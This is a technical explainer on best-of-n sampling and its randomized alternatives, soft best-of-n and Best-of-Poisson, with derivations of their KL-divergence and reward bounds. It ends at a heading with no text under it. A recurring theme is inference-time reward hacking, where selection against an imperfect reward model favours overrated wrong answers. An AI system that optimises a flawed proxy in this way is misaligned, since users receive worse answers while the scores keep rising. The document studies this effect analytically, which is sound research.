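# Soft and randomized alternatives to best-of-n selection

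## Best-of-n selection and why the top score can mislead

Best-of-n selection improves a language model's answers without retraining the model. The model answers the same prompt n times, a reward model scores each answer, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The reward model is usually a second language model, trained on comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. Best-of-n is popular because it is simple and works well. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) cite several studies in which it outperformed reinforcement learning that changed the model's behaviour by the same amount, and note that Meta used it when training Llama 2.

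Best-of-n is vulnerable to errors in the reward model, and no reward model is perfect. Drawing more answers raises the top score on average, but past some point it can make the chosen answer worse. Researchers have developed randomized versions that select less strongly for high scores, including soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. They have also developed procedures, such as HedgeTune, for deciding how strongly to select.

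### One pool, step by step

The language model that writes the answers, before any selection, is the reference policy. The n answers it writes to one prompt form the pool. Suppose the prompt asks for the average speed of a train that covers 120 km in an hour and a half (the right answer is 80 km/h), and that four draws give this invented pool:

| Draw | Answer | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
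| 1 | "180 km/h", no working | −0.9 | no |
| 2 | "80 km/h", no working | 0.3 | yes |
| 3 | "80 km/h", short correct working | 1.4 | yes |
| 4 | "90 km/h", long and confident working with a slip in it | 2.1 | no |

With n = 1, the user gets the first answer, which is wrong. With n = 2 or n = 3, the top-scoring answer is right. With n = 4, the long wrong answer scores highest. The top score rises at every step, from −0.9 to 2.1, even though the last step replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

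The score column is the proxy reward, which a program can compute while it selects. The last column is the true reward, the quality the user wants. In mathematics, an answer key can supply the true reward. For open-ended writing, researchers use human judges, a stronger model acting as judge, or a large "gold" reward model that stands in for people. Selection relies on a proxy because these measurements are usually too slow, too expensive or unavailable when the answer is needed.

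### The winner's curse

In an auction where every bidder estimates the value of the same item, the highest bid tends to come from the bidder who overestimated it most. Economists call this the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the same thing happens to anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value. On average, that option is worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. In their example, which the EA Forum reproduces, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is, on average, 0.85 too high.

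Answers in a pool differ in quality, so a high score partly reflects a better answer and partly scoring error. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives a formula for the error part. On average, the winner's score overstates its quality by m × √(V(1 − ρ)), where V is the variance of the scoring error, ρ is the share of the scores' variance that reflects true quality, and m is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. If quality and error each have variance one, the best of 3 scores about 1.2 above the average answer and the best of 100 about 3.5 above it, and half of each lead reflects higher quality.

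In that model, the winning answer keeps improving as n grows, but by less than its score suggests. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, explains that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and need not involve a bad decision. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) proved that if the proxy reward equals a normally distributed true reward plus independent normal noise, expected true reward always rises with proxy reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model that adds the same constant to every score still ranks the answers perfectly, so best-of-n loses nothing from the error.

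The winner's curse, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses to explain why true reward falls, therefore causes a fall only when the errors are concentrated among the very highest scores. A small simulation in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few rare, overrated answers are enough. In it, a model has sixteen ordinary answers, which make up 96% of draws and have true rewards of roughly 0.55 to 0.85, and eight rare bad ones with true rewards of roughly 0.05 to 0.25. The score is accurate for the ordinary answers but 0.65 too high for the bad ones, which puts two of the bad answers above everything else. A single draw has an average true reward of 0.68. The best of 8 averages 0.75, because 72% of pools that size contain no bad answer.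 The best of 256 averages 0.29, because 92% of those pools contain at least one of the two top-scoring bad answers.

### Proxy rank

Raw scores are hard to compare because reward models use different scales, and a score of 2 may be excellent for one prompt and ordinary for another. Most of the theory therefore replaces an answer's score with its proxy rank, u, which is the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score lower. An answer that outscores 90% of them has u = 0.9. To estimate u, a program can sample a few hundred answers from the reference policy and calculate the share that score lower.

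This conversion is called quantile calibration, or reward calibration. If no two answers tie, the ranks of the reference policy's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and *InfAlign* (2024) shows that for a continuous model this holds for any language model and any reward model. Khalaf and colleagues start by assuming uniform ranks for the same reason. The problem then involves only one number between 0 and 1 instead of probabilities over every possible text.

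Best-of-n becomes very simple on this scale. The winner has rank at most u only if all n answers do, and the chance of that is u × u × … × u, or u^n. The derivative gives the density of the winner's rank:

n·u^(n−1)

If answers are ranked by score from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), the distribution of the winner's rank is flat for n = 1 and concentrates near 1 as n grows, with an average of n/(n+1). The winner comes from the top 1% of the model's answers 1% of the time at n = 1, about 10% of the time at n = 10 and 63% of the time at n = 100. As n grows, the true reward therefore depends on a smaller and smaller share of answers at the top of the ranking, where the reward model has usually had few training examples.

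Replacing scores with ranks doesn't affect which answer best-of-n selects, because the order of the answers stays the same. It does affect methods that weight answers by the size of their scores, such as soft best-of-n. A proof that assumes uniform ranks applies to these methods only if the program converts scores to ranks before weighting the answers.

### KL divergence and the tilted policy

Selection shifts the distribution of answers away from the reference policy's. Researchers usually measure this shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after selection to its probability before, averaged over the answers that selection returns. It is zero when selection changes nothing, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Researchers want it small because, as Beirami and colleagues put it, a policy close to the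 reference largely keeps the reference model's abilities.

For best-of-n with continuous scores, the density above gives the value directly. The average of log(n·u^(n−1)) is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u for the winner is −1/n. Hence

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

which is 0.19 nats at n = 2, 1.8 at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. Once n is large, doubling the pool adds about 0.7 nats.

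Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which several earlier papers treated as exact for language models, is an upper bound. For example, if a model has only two possible answers and they are equally likely, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The gap is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. The formula is therefore nearly exact for long free-form text, where the model rarely produces the same answer twice, and much less reliable when the model often gives the same answer. Mroueh and Nitsure (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derive the same bound in a different way and also give bounds for other measures of divergence.

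With a reward and a measure of distance in hand, one can ask for the best possible trade between them. The standard objective is to choose the policy that maximizes

expected reward − (1/β) × KL

where β sets how much reward counts against distance. The solution is the tilted policy, which multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(β × reward) and divides by a constant, Z, so that the probabilities sum to one. To see why, rearrange the objective for an arbitrary policy: it equals (1/β) × (log Z − the KL divergence of that policy from the tilted one). The second term is zero for the tilted policy itself and lowers the total for every other policy. (Notation varies. Khalaf and colleagues write λ for β, while Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, write λ for 1/β.)

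Best-of-n nearly reaches this optimum. If ranks are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of 2 samples has an average rank of 2/3 and a KL divergence of 0.193 nats. A tilted policy with β of about 2.15 has the same average rank and a KL divergence of 0.173 nats.

A language model cannot sample from the tilted policy directly. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but the reward is defined only for the finished answer. To give the next token its tilted probability, a program would have to sum exp(β × reward) over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a hundred tokens still to write, that is about 10^470 continuations. If the highest possible reward is known, rejection sampling avoids this sum by drawing whole answers and accepting each with a probability that rises with its reward, but the number of draws has no upper limit. Soft best-of-n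 and Best-of-Poisson are attempts to approximate the tilted policy with an ordinary pool of samples.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made the first careful measurement of what happens when selection goes too far. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its scores and ran best-of-n against the smaller models. As n grew, the gold reward first rose and then fell. It followed the curve d × (a − b × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the reward model, so the peak lies at d = a/(2b). They chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10 nats.

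The amount of selection that helps depends on the reward model's training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL divergence exceeds that logarithm, further selection adds little gain and risks reducing it. A tenfold increase in labelled data raises this threshold by only a fixed amount.

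Schweisthal and colleagues give a recent example that uses an answer key instead of a gold model. Their paper is mainly about an estimator for choosing n, but it uses 512 stored answers to each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They used two reward models of similar size to select among these answers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a single answer to the best of 256.

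| Reference policy | Selected by OASST-RM-2.1 | Selected by Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.23 | +23.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | +15.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | +3.11 |

With the weaker reward model, OASST, the average score of the selected answer kept rising as n grew for all three language models, while accuracy peaked and then dropped, so the scores did not show when accuracy began to fall. For Gemma, the drop was slight and left a clear gain over a single answer. For Qwen, the strongest of the three, the best setting was n = 1, so any selection reduced accuracy. These results come from small models on one kind of task, and the losses are modest. Changing the reward model made far more difference here than any choice of n could have.

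In best-of-n, n gives only coarse control over how strongly an imperfect reward model influences which answer is returned. Going from n = 1 to n = 2 raises the average rank of the returned answer from 0.5 to 0.67, and no setting gives a value in between. Soft best-of-n also draws n answers, but it returns one at random with probability proportional to exp(β × proxy reward), where β is an inverse temperature. At β = 0 it ignores the scores, and at very large β it approaches best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson always returns the top-scoring answer but randomizes the size of the pool, drawing one answer plus a Poisson-distributed number of others with mean μ. For each of the controls n, β and μ, the peak setting is the value that maximizes expected true reward.

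## Proofs about soft best-of-n

Verdun and colleagues define soft best-of-n in three steps:

1. Draw n answers independently from the reference policy and score each one.
2. Give answer i the weight w_i = exp(β × r_i), where r_i is its score.
3. Return one answer at random, choosing answer i with probability w_i / (w_1 + … + w_n).

In the pool of train-speed answers above, the scores were −0.9, 0.3, 1.4 and 2.1. At β = 1 the weights are 0.41, 1.35, 4.06 and 8.17. The user gets the long wrong answer 58% of the time and one of the two right answers 39% of the time, whereas best-of-4 always returns the long wrong answer. At β = 3 the user gets the long wrong answer 89% of the time.

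When β = 0, soft best-of-n samples from the reference policy for any n. As β grows with n fixed, its output distribution approaches that of best-of-n. If β is fixed and n grows, the distribution approaches the tilted policy. If both grow without limit, only the highest-scoring answers the model can produce remain.

Statisticians have long used the same procedure under the name sampling-importance-resampling. They draw a sample from a convenient distribution, then pick one member with probability proportional to its density under the target distribution divided by its density under the one they sampled from. *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) credits the procedure to a 1988 paper by Donald Rubin. For soft best-of-n, the target distribution is the tilted policy, so the statistical theory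 applies directly.

### Two derivations of the rule

The exponential weights may look arbitrary. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, derive them from an optimization problem. Fix a pool, and let p_i be the probability of returning answer i. Maximizing the expected score alone puts all the probability on the top answer, which is best-of-n. To soften this, they penalize low entropy. Entropy is H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i, which is zero when one answer is certain and log n when all n are equally likely. The problem is then to choose p to maximize

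Σ p_i r_i + (1/β) × H(p)

The entropy of p is log n minus its KL divergence from the uniform distribution on the pool, so the objective is, up to a constant, the one that defines the tilted policy, with the n sampled answers in place of the reference policy. Its only solution is the uniform distribution reweighted by exp(β × r_i), which is soft best-of-n. All of the method's error comes from using a sample instead of the reference policy.

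Aminian and colleagues also give a version that needs no normalizing sum. It draws an independent random number G_i for each answer from the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a value below g is exp(−exp(−g)), and returns the answer with the largest β × r_i + G_i. That answer also has the smallest exp(−G_i)/w_i. The number exp(−G_i) has an exponential distribution with rate one, like the waiting time for a random event that happens once a minute on average, and dividing it by w_i changes the rate to w_i. The chance that one of several such events happens first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates. This is the probability in step 3, so the two versions are the same rule.

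In this form, soft best-of-n is ordinary best-of-n with Gumbel noise of standard deviation about 1.28/β added to each score. The noise doesn't depend on what the answer contains, so it weakens the selection without favouring any kind of answer, whereas a reward model's own errors can favour the same kinds every time.

### Why the reward's scale matters

If two answers are in the same pool, the odds of returning one instead of the other are exp(β × the difference in their scores). Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, but multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. At β = 2, an answer that scores one point higher than another is 7.4 times as likely to be returned. If a second reward model scores the same answers on a scale ten times as wide, the factor is about 485 million, and soft best-of-n is practically the same as best-of-n.

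The problem also arises within a single reward model. If the scores of the answers differ by a tenth of a point on one prompt and by five points on another, the same value of β barely favors the higher-scoring answers on the first prompt and strongly favors them on the second. A published value of β is therefore hard to interpret without the spread of the scores.

Proxy ranks remove this difficulty because they stay the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the raw scores. Aminian and colleagues use ranks for this reason, and in their experiments they estimated them from 256 answers per prompt. However, ranks require extra sampling and discard the size of the gaps between scores, so a narrow lead and a huge one can count the same.

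### The exact output distribution

Let P(x) be the reference probability of an answer x, w(x) its weight, and Z the average weight over the reference policy. Soft best-of-n returns x if some draw produces x and step 3 then picks that draw. The first draw produces x with probability P(x). Given that, step 3 picks it with probability w(x) divided by the sum of w(x) and the other n − 1 weights. All n draws are alike, so the total is n times the product:

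P_n(x) = P(x) × w(x) × E[ n / (w(x) + W_1 + … + W_(n−1)) ]

Here W_1 to W_(n−1) are the weights of the other draws, and E is the average over them. This formula is Lemma 1 of Verdun and colleagues. The tilted policy has probability P*(x) = P(x) × w(x)/Z. Soft best-of-n differs only in dividing by the average weight in a random pool that contains x, instead of the true average Z.

Selection makes an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, because the chance of picking a given draw is at most one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the other weights are each at least exp(−β) times w(x), so the factor is at most n/(1 + (n−1) × exp(−β)). Aminian and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the reference policy is at most the logarithm of this expression. The bound is exact at β = 0, where it is zero, but loose elsewhere. At β = 2 and n = 16 it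 is 1.66 nats, while on proxy ranks the tilted policy with β = 2, which soft best-of-n approaches as the pool grows, is only 0.15 nats from the reference policy.

### A bound on the distance from the tilted policy

Verdun and colleagues measure how well soft best-of-n approximates its target by the KL divergence of P* from P_n, which is the average of log(P*(x)/P_n(x)) over answers x drawn from the tilted policy. Unlike the divergence from the reference policy, this divergence measures error, so smaller is always better.

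Their proof has two steps, and both use Jensen's inequality, which compares the average of a curved function with the function of the average. First, the average of 1/s over a random positive s is at least 1 divided by the average of s. Applied to the exact formula, this gives

P_n(x) ≥ P(x) × w(x) × n / (w(x) + (n−1) × Z)

Dividing P*(x) by the right-hand side gives 1 + (w(x)/Z − 1)/n, so the KL divergence is at most the average of log(1 + (w(x)/Z − 1)/n) over the tilted policy. Second, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. The average of w(x)/Z over the tilted policy is E[w²]/Z², or 1 + CV², where CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights: their standard deviation divided by their mean under the reference policy. Hence

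KL ≤ log(1 + CV²/n)

For rewards between 0 and 1, the weights lie between 1 and exp(β), and CV² is at most sinh²(β/2), where sinh(a) = (exp(a) − exp(−a))/2. Since log(1 + a) never exceeds a, the divergence is at most sinh²(β/2)/n. At β = 2 and n = 16, this bound is 0.086 nats. At β = 10, it takes about 55,000 samples to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1 nats. For a given n, the divergence is guaranteed to be below ε for any β up to log(1 + 4nε). With ε = 0.1, this limit is about 2 for 16 samples and about 6 for 1,000.

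The figure of 55,000 is for an unusual worst case. CV² is largest when every answer scores exactly 0 or 1 and the fraction scoring 1 is 1/(1 + exp(β)), or about one in 22,000 at β = 10. The tilted policy gives the answers scoring 1 half of the probability, so selecting from a pool that seldom contains any of them cannot approximate it.

This case cannot occur with proxy ranks, because they are spread evenly. For them, CV² is (β/2) × (exp(β) + 1)/(exp(β) − 1) − 1, which is only 4.0 at β = 10. Raw scores need not lie between 0 and 1, so their CV² can be far higher than the worst case for scores in that range. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation one, CV² is exp(β²) − 1. The table gives the number of draws at which CV²/n falls to 0.1.

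| β | Worst case, scores from 0 to 1 | Proxy ranks | Standard normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 14 | 4 | 536 |
| 5 | 367 | 16 | 7 × 10^11 |
| 10 | 55,062 | 41 | 3 × 10^44 |

These draw counts are sufficient but not necessary. Still, they vary so much across each row that β means little on its own, and anyone who works with ranks can largely ignore the figure of 55,000.

### The shortfall in expected reward

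A similar argument bounds the reward that soft best-of-n loses by using a finite pool. If rewards are between 0 and 1, no weight exceeds exp(β). Substituting this into the first inequality gives P_n(x) ≥ P*(x) × n/(n + M) for every answer x, where M = exp(β)/Z − 1. Multiplying by the reward and summing over answers shows that the expected reward is at least n/(n + M) times the tilted policy's. The relative shortfall is therefore at most M/(n + M).

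For example, suppose a model has three possible answers, with probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 0.5 and 1. At β = 2 the distributions are as follows.

| Reward | Reference policy | Soft best-of-4 | Tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.570 | 0.451 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.306 | 0.327 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.124 | 0.222 |
| Expected reward | 0.150 | 0.277 | 0.386 |

With four draws, the middle answer's share is close to its target, but the rare top answer gets little more than half of its target share because 81% of pools of four do not contain it. Expected reward falls 28% short of the tilted policy's, well within the 46% that the bound allows with M = 3.44. The KL divergence is 0.046, also well below its bound of 0.181.

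For rewards with no upper limit but thin tails, Verdun and colleagues prove only that the shortfall is at most of order 1/√n. A theorem by Deligiannidis and colleagues gives a faster rate for large pools. If certain averages involving the weights are finite, n times the error in the average of any quantity tends to a constant as n grows. Normally distributed rewards meet these conditions, so their shortfall also shrinks like 1/n.

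### The true rate of convergence

The upper bound on the KL divergence falls like 1/n. Verdun and colleagues describe this rate as sharp, meaning that in some cases the divergence falls no faster. They support this with an explicit formula for a model with two possible answers, in which the divergence is CV²/n plus smaller terms. They also give a lower bound of order 1/√n on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers. The square of that distance gives a lower bound on the KL divergence, so this result would imply that the divergence is at least of order 1/n as well.

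A small calculation that is not in their paper contradicts both. Let the two answers be equally likely, with weights 1 and 3. The tilted policy then returns the favoured answer with probability 0.75. With two draws, a quarter of pools contain only the favoured answer. Half contain one of each, and soft best-of-n picks the favoured answer from these with probability 0.75. It therefore returns the favoured answer with overall probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. Larger pools work the same way.

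| n | Probability of favoured answer | Shortfall from 0.75 | Actual KL | CV²/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.035 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.671 | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.694 | 0.056 | 0.008 | 0.0625 |

With two possible answers, the shortfall equals the total variation distance. It falls roughly as 1/n, not 1/√n, and the KL divergence falls roughly as 1/n². At n = 4, the explicit formula is already eight times too high.

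The formula is wrong because of how its derivation approximates the average of 1/(w(x) + W_1 + … + W_(n−1)). The derivation drops a term of order 1/n² as negligible, but the exact distribution multiplies that average by n, so the dropped term contributes at order 1/n. Without it, the two probabilities at n = 4 are 0.667 and 0.286, which sum to 0.952 instead of 1. The divergence of CV²/n is, to leading order, this missing probability.

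Keeping the term gives

P_n(x)/P*(x) = 1 + (1 + CV² − w(x)/Z)/n + terms of order 1/n²

The 1/n term averages to zero under the tilted policy because the probabilities sum to one. The KL divergence is the average of minus the logarithm of this ratio, so its 1/n term is also zero. This leaves V/(2n²), where V is the variance of w(x)/Z under the tilted policy. In the example, V is 0.1875, so the divergence at n = 100 is about 0.00001, compared with 0.0025 from the formula. The expansion applies to any bounded reward at a fixed β, not only when there are two answers.

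Deligiannidis and colleagues show that the total variation distance for sampling-importance-resampling is of order exactly 1/n. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, had already proved an upper bound of the same order, showing that the error in the average of any quantity between −1 and 1 is at most 12(1 + CV²)/n. This rules out a lower bound of order 1/√n for large n. The proof of the 1/√n bound sets a free parameter proportional to 1/√n and then discards a term as exponentially small, but with that choice the term's exponent does not grow with n.

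The proof of the upper bound is still sound, but the bound is pessimistic for large pools. There, doubling n halves the bound but cuts the actual divergence to about a quarter. The shortfall in expected reward, however, generally shrinks only like 1/n.

The independent Metropolis–Hastings algorithm can turn n draws into one answer from the tilted policy more accurately than soft best-of-n. It goes through the draws in order, keeping one answer at a time. If the next draw has a higher weight than the current answer, it replaces that answer. Otherwise, it replaces it with probability equal to the ratio of the new weight to the old. After the last draw, it returns the current answer. In the example with weights 1 and 3, each further draw cuts the shortfall to a third of its previous value, so the shortfall after four draws is 0.009, compared with 0.056 for soft best-of-n. When the weights are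 bounded, the error always falls geometrically, though the rate can be slow. Deligiannidis and colleagues conclude that the algorithm has a smaller bias than soft best-of-n under fairly general conditions.

### Long sequences

So far an answer has been a single item. Verdun and colleagues also study answers made of m symbols, each drawn independently by the model. The reward is the average of the symbols' scores. They compare choosing among n whole answers with choosing among n candidates for each symbol.

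Selecting among whole blocks becomes less effective as blocks get longer because, by the law of large numbers, long random blocks all have nearly the same average score. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the chance that a block of m symbols beats the mean by ε is at most exp(−2mε²). For ε = 0.1, this bound is about one in 7 at m = 100 and one in 485 million at m = 1,000, so best-of-n needs a pool that grows exponentially with block length to secure a fixed gain. Selecting symbol by symbol avoids this problem, since if half of all symbols are good, the better of two candidates is good three times in four, whatever the block length.

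Suppose that every symbol has weight 1 or 3 with equal probability, as in the two-answer example, and that a block's weight is the product of its symbols' weights. Then 1 + CV² is 1.25 for each symbol and, because the symbols are independent, 1.25^m for a block of m symbols. Agapiou and colleagues give the same result for product distributions in general. The theorem of Verdun and colleagues instead raises CV² to the power m. In this example that gives 0.25^m, which shrinks with length and would make long blocks easier to handle than short ones. Their conclusion about exponential growth is still correct. With 50 symbols, the corrected bound needs about 700,000 blocks to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1.

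That number is an upper limit on what is needed. There is also a lower limit, because selection makes no answer more than n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The divergence of the tilted policy from soft best-of-n is therefore at least D − log n, where D is the tilted policy's divergence from the reference policy. Here D is 0.131 per symbol, so reaching a divergence of 0.1 takes at least about 630 blocks when m = 50 and at least 2 × 10^28 when m = 500.

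When selection is done symbol by symbol, the divergences for the individual symbols add. With n candidates for each of m symbols, the total is at most 0.25 × m/n, so 125 candidates per symbol keep it to at most 0.1 when m = 50. The number of candidates needed per symbol grows only in proportion to m. The method needs 6,250 scores for one 50-symbol block and a reward model that can score an unfinished answer. In practice, the closest to such a model are process reward models, which score each step in a chain of reasoning.

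How far this applies to language models depends on the reward. The exponential growth assumes that the tilt on each symbol stays the same as the block gets longer, which requires β to rise in proportion to m because the reward is an average over the block. At a fixed β, the tilt on each symbol fades as the block grows, and long blocks need no more draws than short ones. Agapiou and colleagues point out that the collapse comes from having many coordinates that matter about equally, and that added dimensions do little harm if they matter less and less. A score that mostly reflects whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right does not behave like the average of a thousand independent parts.

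With proxy ranks, the number of draws needed depends only on β, not on block length. Length does affect the score that a high rank corresponds to. For example, if each of a block's 1,000 symbols scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, the block needs an average score of only about 0.54 to be in the top 1%.

### Convergence to a faulty reward

All of these proofs use a single reward r to set the weights, define the tilted policy, and compute the expected reward. In practice the weights come from the proxy reward, so soft best-of-n converges to the policy tilted by the proxy, which reflects the proxy's errors.

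Suppose the rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 in the three-answer example are proxy scores, and the true rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 0, so the rare top-scoring answer is worthless. Expected proxy reward rises from 0.150 to 0.277 with four draws and to 0.386 in the limit, as before. Expected true reward falls from 0.535 to 0.530 with four draws and to 0.487 in the limit. The answers get worse as n grows, even though the approximation to the tilted policy improves and every bound above holds.

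## Proofs about Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n gives finer control than best-of-n but, as Khalaf and colleagues note in the slides for their conference talk, it needs two settings, n and β. Best-of-Poisson has one, μ, which can take any value from zero upward. For each prompt it works as follows:

1. Draw a whole number k from the Poisson distribution with mean μ, which gives k the probability exp(−μ) × μ^k / k!.
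2. Draw k + 1 answers from the reference policy and score each one.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

The extra answer is needed because a Poisson number can be zero, which would leave nothing to return. That would happen 37% of the time at μ = 1 and 1.8% at μ = 4. With the extra answer, μ = 0 reproduces the reference policy, and the pool has μ + 1 answers on average.

### The winner's rank, its mean and its KL divergence

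If proxy ranks are uniform, the winner of a pool of k + 1 answers has rank at most u with probability u^(k+1). Averaging this over the Poisson distribution gives the chance that Best-of-Poisson returns an answer of rank at most u:

u × Σ exp(−μ) × (μu)^k / k! = u × exp(μ(u−1))

The sum over k is the power series of exp(μu), which is how an exponential like the tilted policy's enters. The derivative is the density of the winner's rank:

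(1 + μu) × exp(μ(u−1))

The mean of a number between 0 and 1 is one minus the area under its cumulative probability, so the mean rank is

1 − 1/μ + (1 − exp(−μ))/μ²

The KL divergence from the reference policy is the average of the logarithm of the density, log(1 + μu) + μ(u−1). The second term averages to μ times the mean rank minus μ. For the first, substitute t = 1 + μu and integrate by parts. The total is

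KL = log(μ+1) − 1 + (exp(−(μ+1))/μ) × ∫ (exp(t)/t) dt, with t running from 1 to μ+1

The integral has no elementary form, but standard software can compute it as the difference of two values of the exponential integral function. At μ = 4, the three terms are 1.609, −1 and 0.064, which total 0.674 nats. Best-of-n with the same average number of draws, n = μ + 1, has the same first two terms, but its last term is 1/(μ+1), which is 0.2 here.

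### Distance from the tilted policy

On ranks, the tilted policy has density proportional to exp(βu), so its log-density is a straight line with slope β. For Best-of-Poisson, the slope is μ + μ/(1 + μu). At μ = 4, it falls from 8 at the lowest rank to 4.8 at the highest, and it is close to 5 over the upper ranks, where most selected answers lie. The tilted policy with the same mean rank has a constant slope of 5.14. The slope for best-of-5 is 4/u, which is infinite at the lowest rank, so best-of-5 avoids poor answers more strictly than the tilted policy.

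Khalaf and colleagues compare the two policies at equal expected reward, using the proxy rank as the reward. For each μ, they find the β that gives the tilted policy the same mean rank, then calculate the difference between the two KL divergences. They report that Best-of-Poisson's divergence is higher by at most 0.007 nats.

That statement is partly proved and partly computed. The formulas for both divergences are exact, and the difference cannot be negative because no policy with the same mean rank has a lower KL divergence than the tilted one. The ceiling of 0.007 comes from solving for β numerically over a range of μ and has no proof covering every value. Khalaf and colleagues lower the ceiling to 0.0008 in the conference version. An independent calculation from the exact formulas supports the lower figure. The difference is 0.0001 at μ = 1, peaks at about 0.0007 near μ = 3.5 and falls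 below 0.0001 by μ = 10.

The small difference between the two divergences also limits how much the two policies can differ, though the paper does not include this result. The logarithm of the tilted density is linear in u, so its average is the same for any two policies with the same mean rank. The difference between the two divergences therefore equals the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson from the tilted policy. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence, so the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of answers differ by at most about two percentage points. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policies' expected true rewards also differ by at most about 0.02. Best-of-Poisson therefore returns answers with nearly the same probabilities as the tilted policy, including any bad answers that the proxy overrates.

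The copy becomes exact with a small change to the algorithm, again by a calculation that is not in the paper. Instead of adding one answer to every pool, draw the Poisson number again whenever it is zero, and use it as the pool size. The winner then has rank at most u with probability

(exp(μu) − 1)/(exp(μ) − 1)

which is the tilted policy's own cumulative probability, with β = μ. Repeating the draw costs nothing, because the program has not generated any answers yet. The exact version needs slightly larger pools for the same mean rank. A mean rank of 0.811 takes 5.17 answers on average, compared with 5 for Best-of-Poisson.

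### Comparison with best-of-n

The table shows values calculated from the exact formulas for a few settings. The last column is the lowest KL divergence that any policy with the same mean rank can have.

| Method | Average draws | Mean rank | KL | Tilted policy's KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.1931 | 0.1726 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 1 | 2 | 0.632 | 0.1072 | 0.1070 |
| Best-of-5 | 5 | 0.833 | 0.8094 | 0.7944 |
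| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 4 | 5 | 0.811 | 0.6739 | 0.6733 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 4.75 | 5.75 | 0.833 | 0.7949 | 0.7944 |

Best-of-5 exceeds the minimum by only 0.015 nats, and the largest excess for any n is 0.023 nats, at n = 3. Best-of-Poisson removes nearly all of this small excess.

Best-of-Poisson also needs more answers on average than best-of-n to reach the same mean rank. Its pool size is random, and the winner's average rank rises more slowly as the pool grows, so going from five answers to seven raises the rank less than going from five to three lowers it. With five draws on average, Best-of-Poisson reaches a mean rank of 0.811, while best-of-5 reaches 0.833. To match best-of-5, Best-of-Poisson needs 15% more draws, and its KL divergence is then 0.0145 nats lower, which is a poor trade when compute is the main concern.

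The reduction in KL divergence comes from mixing. At μ = 4, the KL divergences of the best-of-n policies average 0.765 nats, weighted by how often each pool size occurs, but the mixture's divergence is 0.674 nats. KL divergence is convex, so a mixture of policies is never further from the reference policy than its components are on average.

Best-of-Poisson still offers continuous control over the KL divergence. A user who wants a divergence of 0.1, which lies between the values for n = 1 and n = 2, can get it with μ slightly below 1. A simpler method also fills the gaps between values of n by returning the best-of-n answer with probability α and an ordinary draw otherwise. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) notes that this mixture reaches arbitrarily small divergences. With n = 2 and α = 0.79, it has the same mean rank as Best-of-Poisson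 with μ = 1, which is 0.632. Its KL divergence is slightly higher (0.113 versus 0.107), but it uses fewer draws on average (1.79 versus 2). The distinctive advantage of Best-of-Poisson is that it closely follows the tilted policy at every level of divergence with the same simple rule.

### The best fixed n sets a limit on true reward

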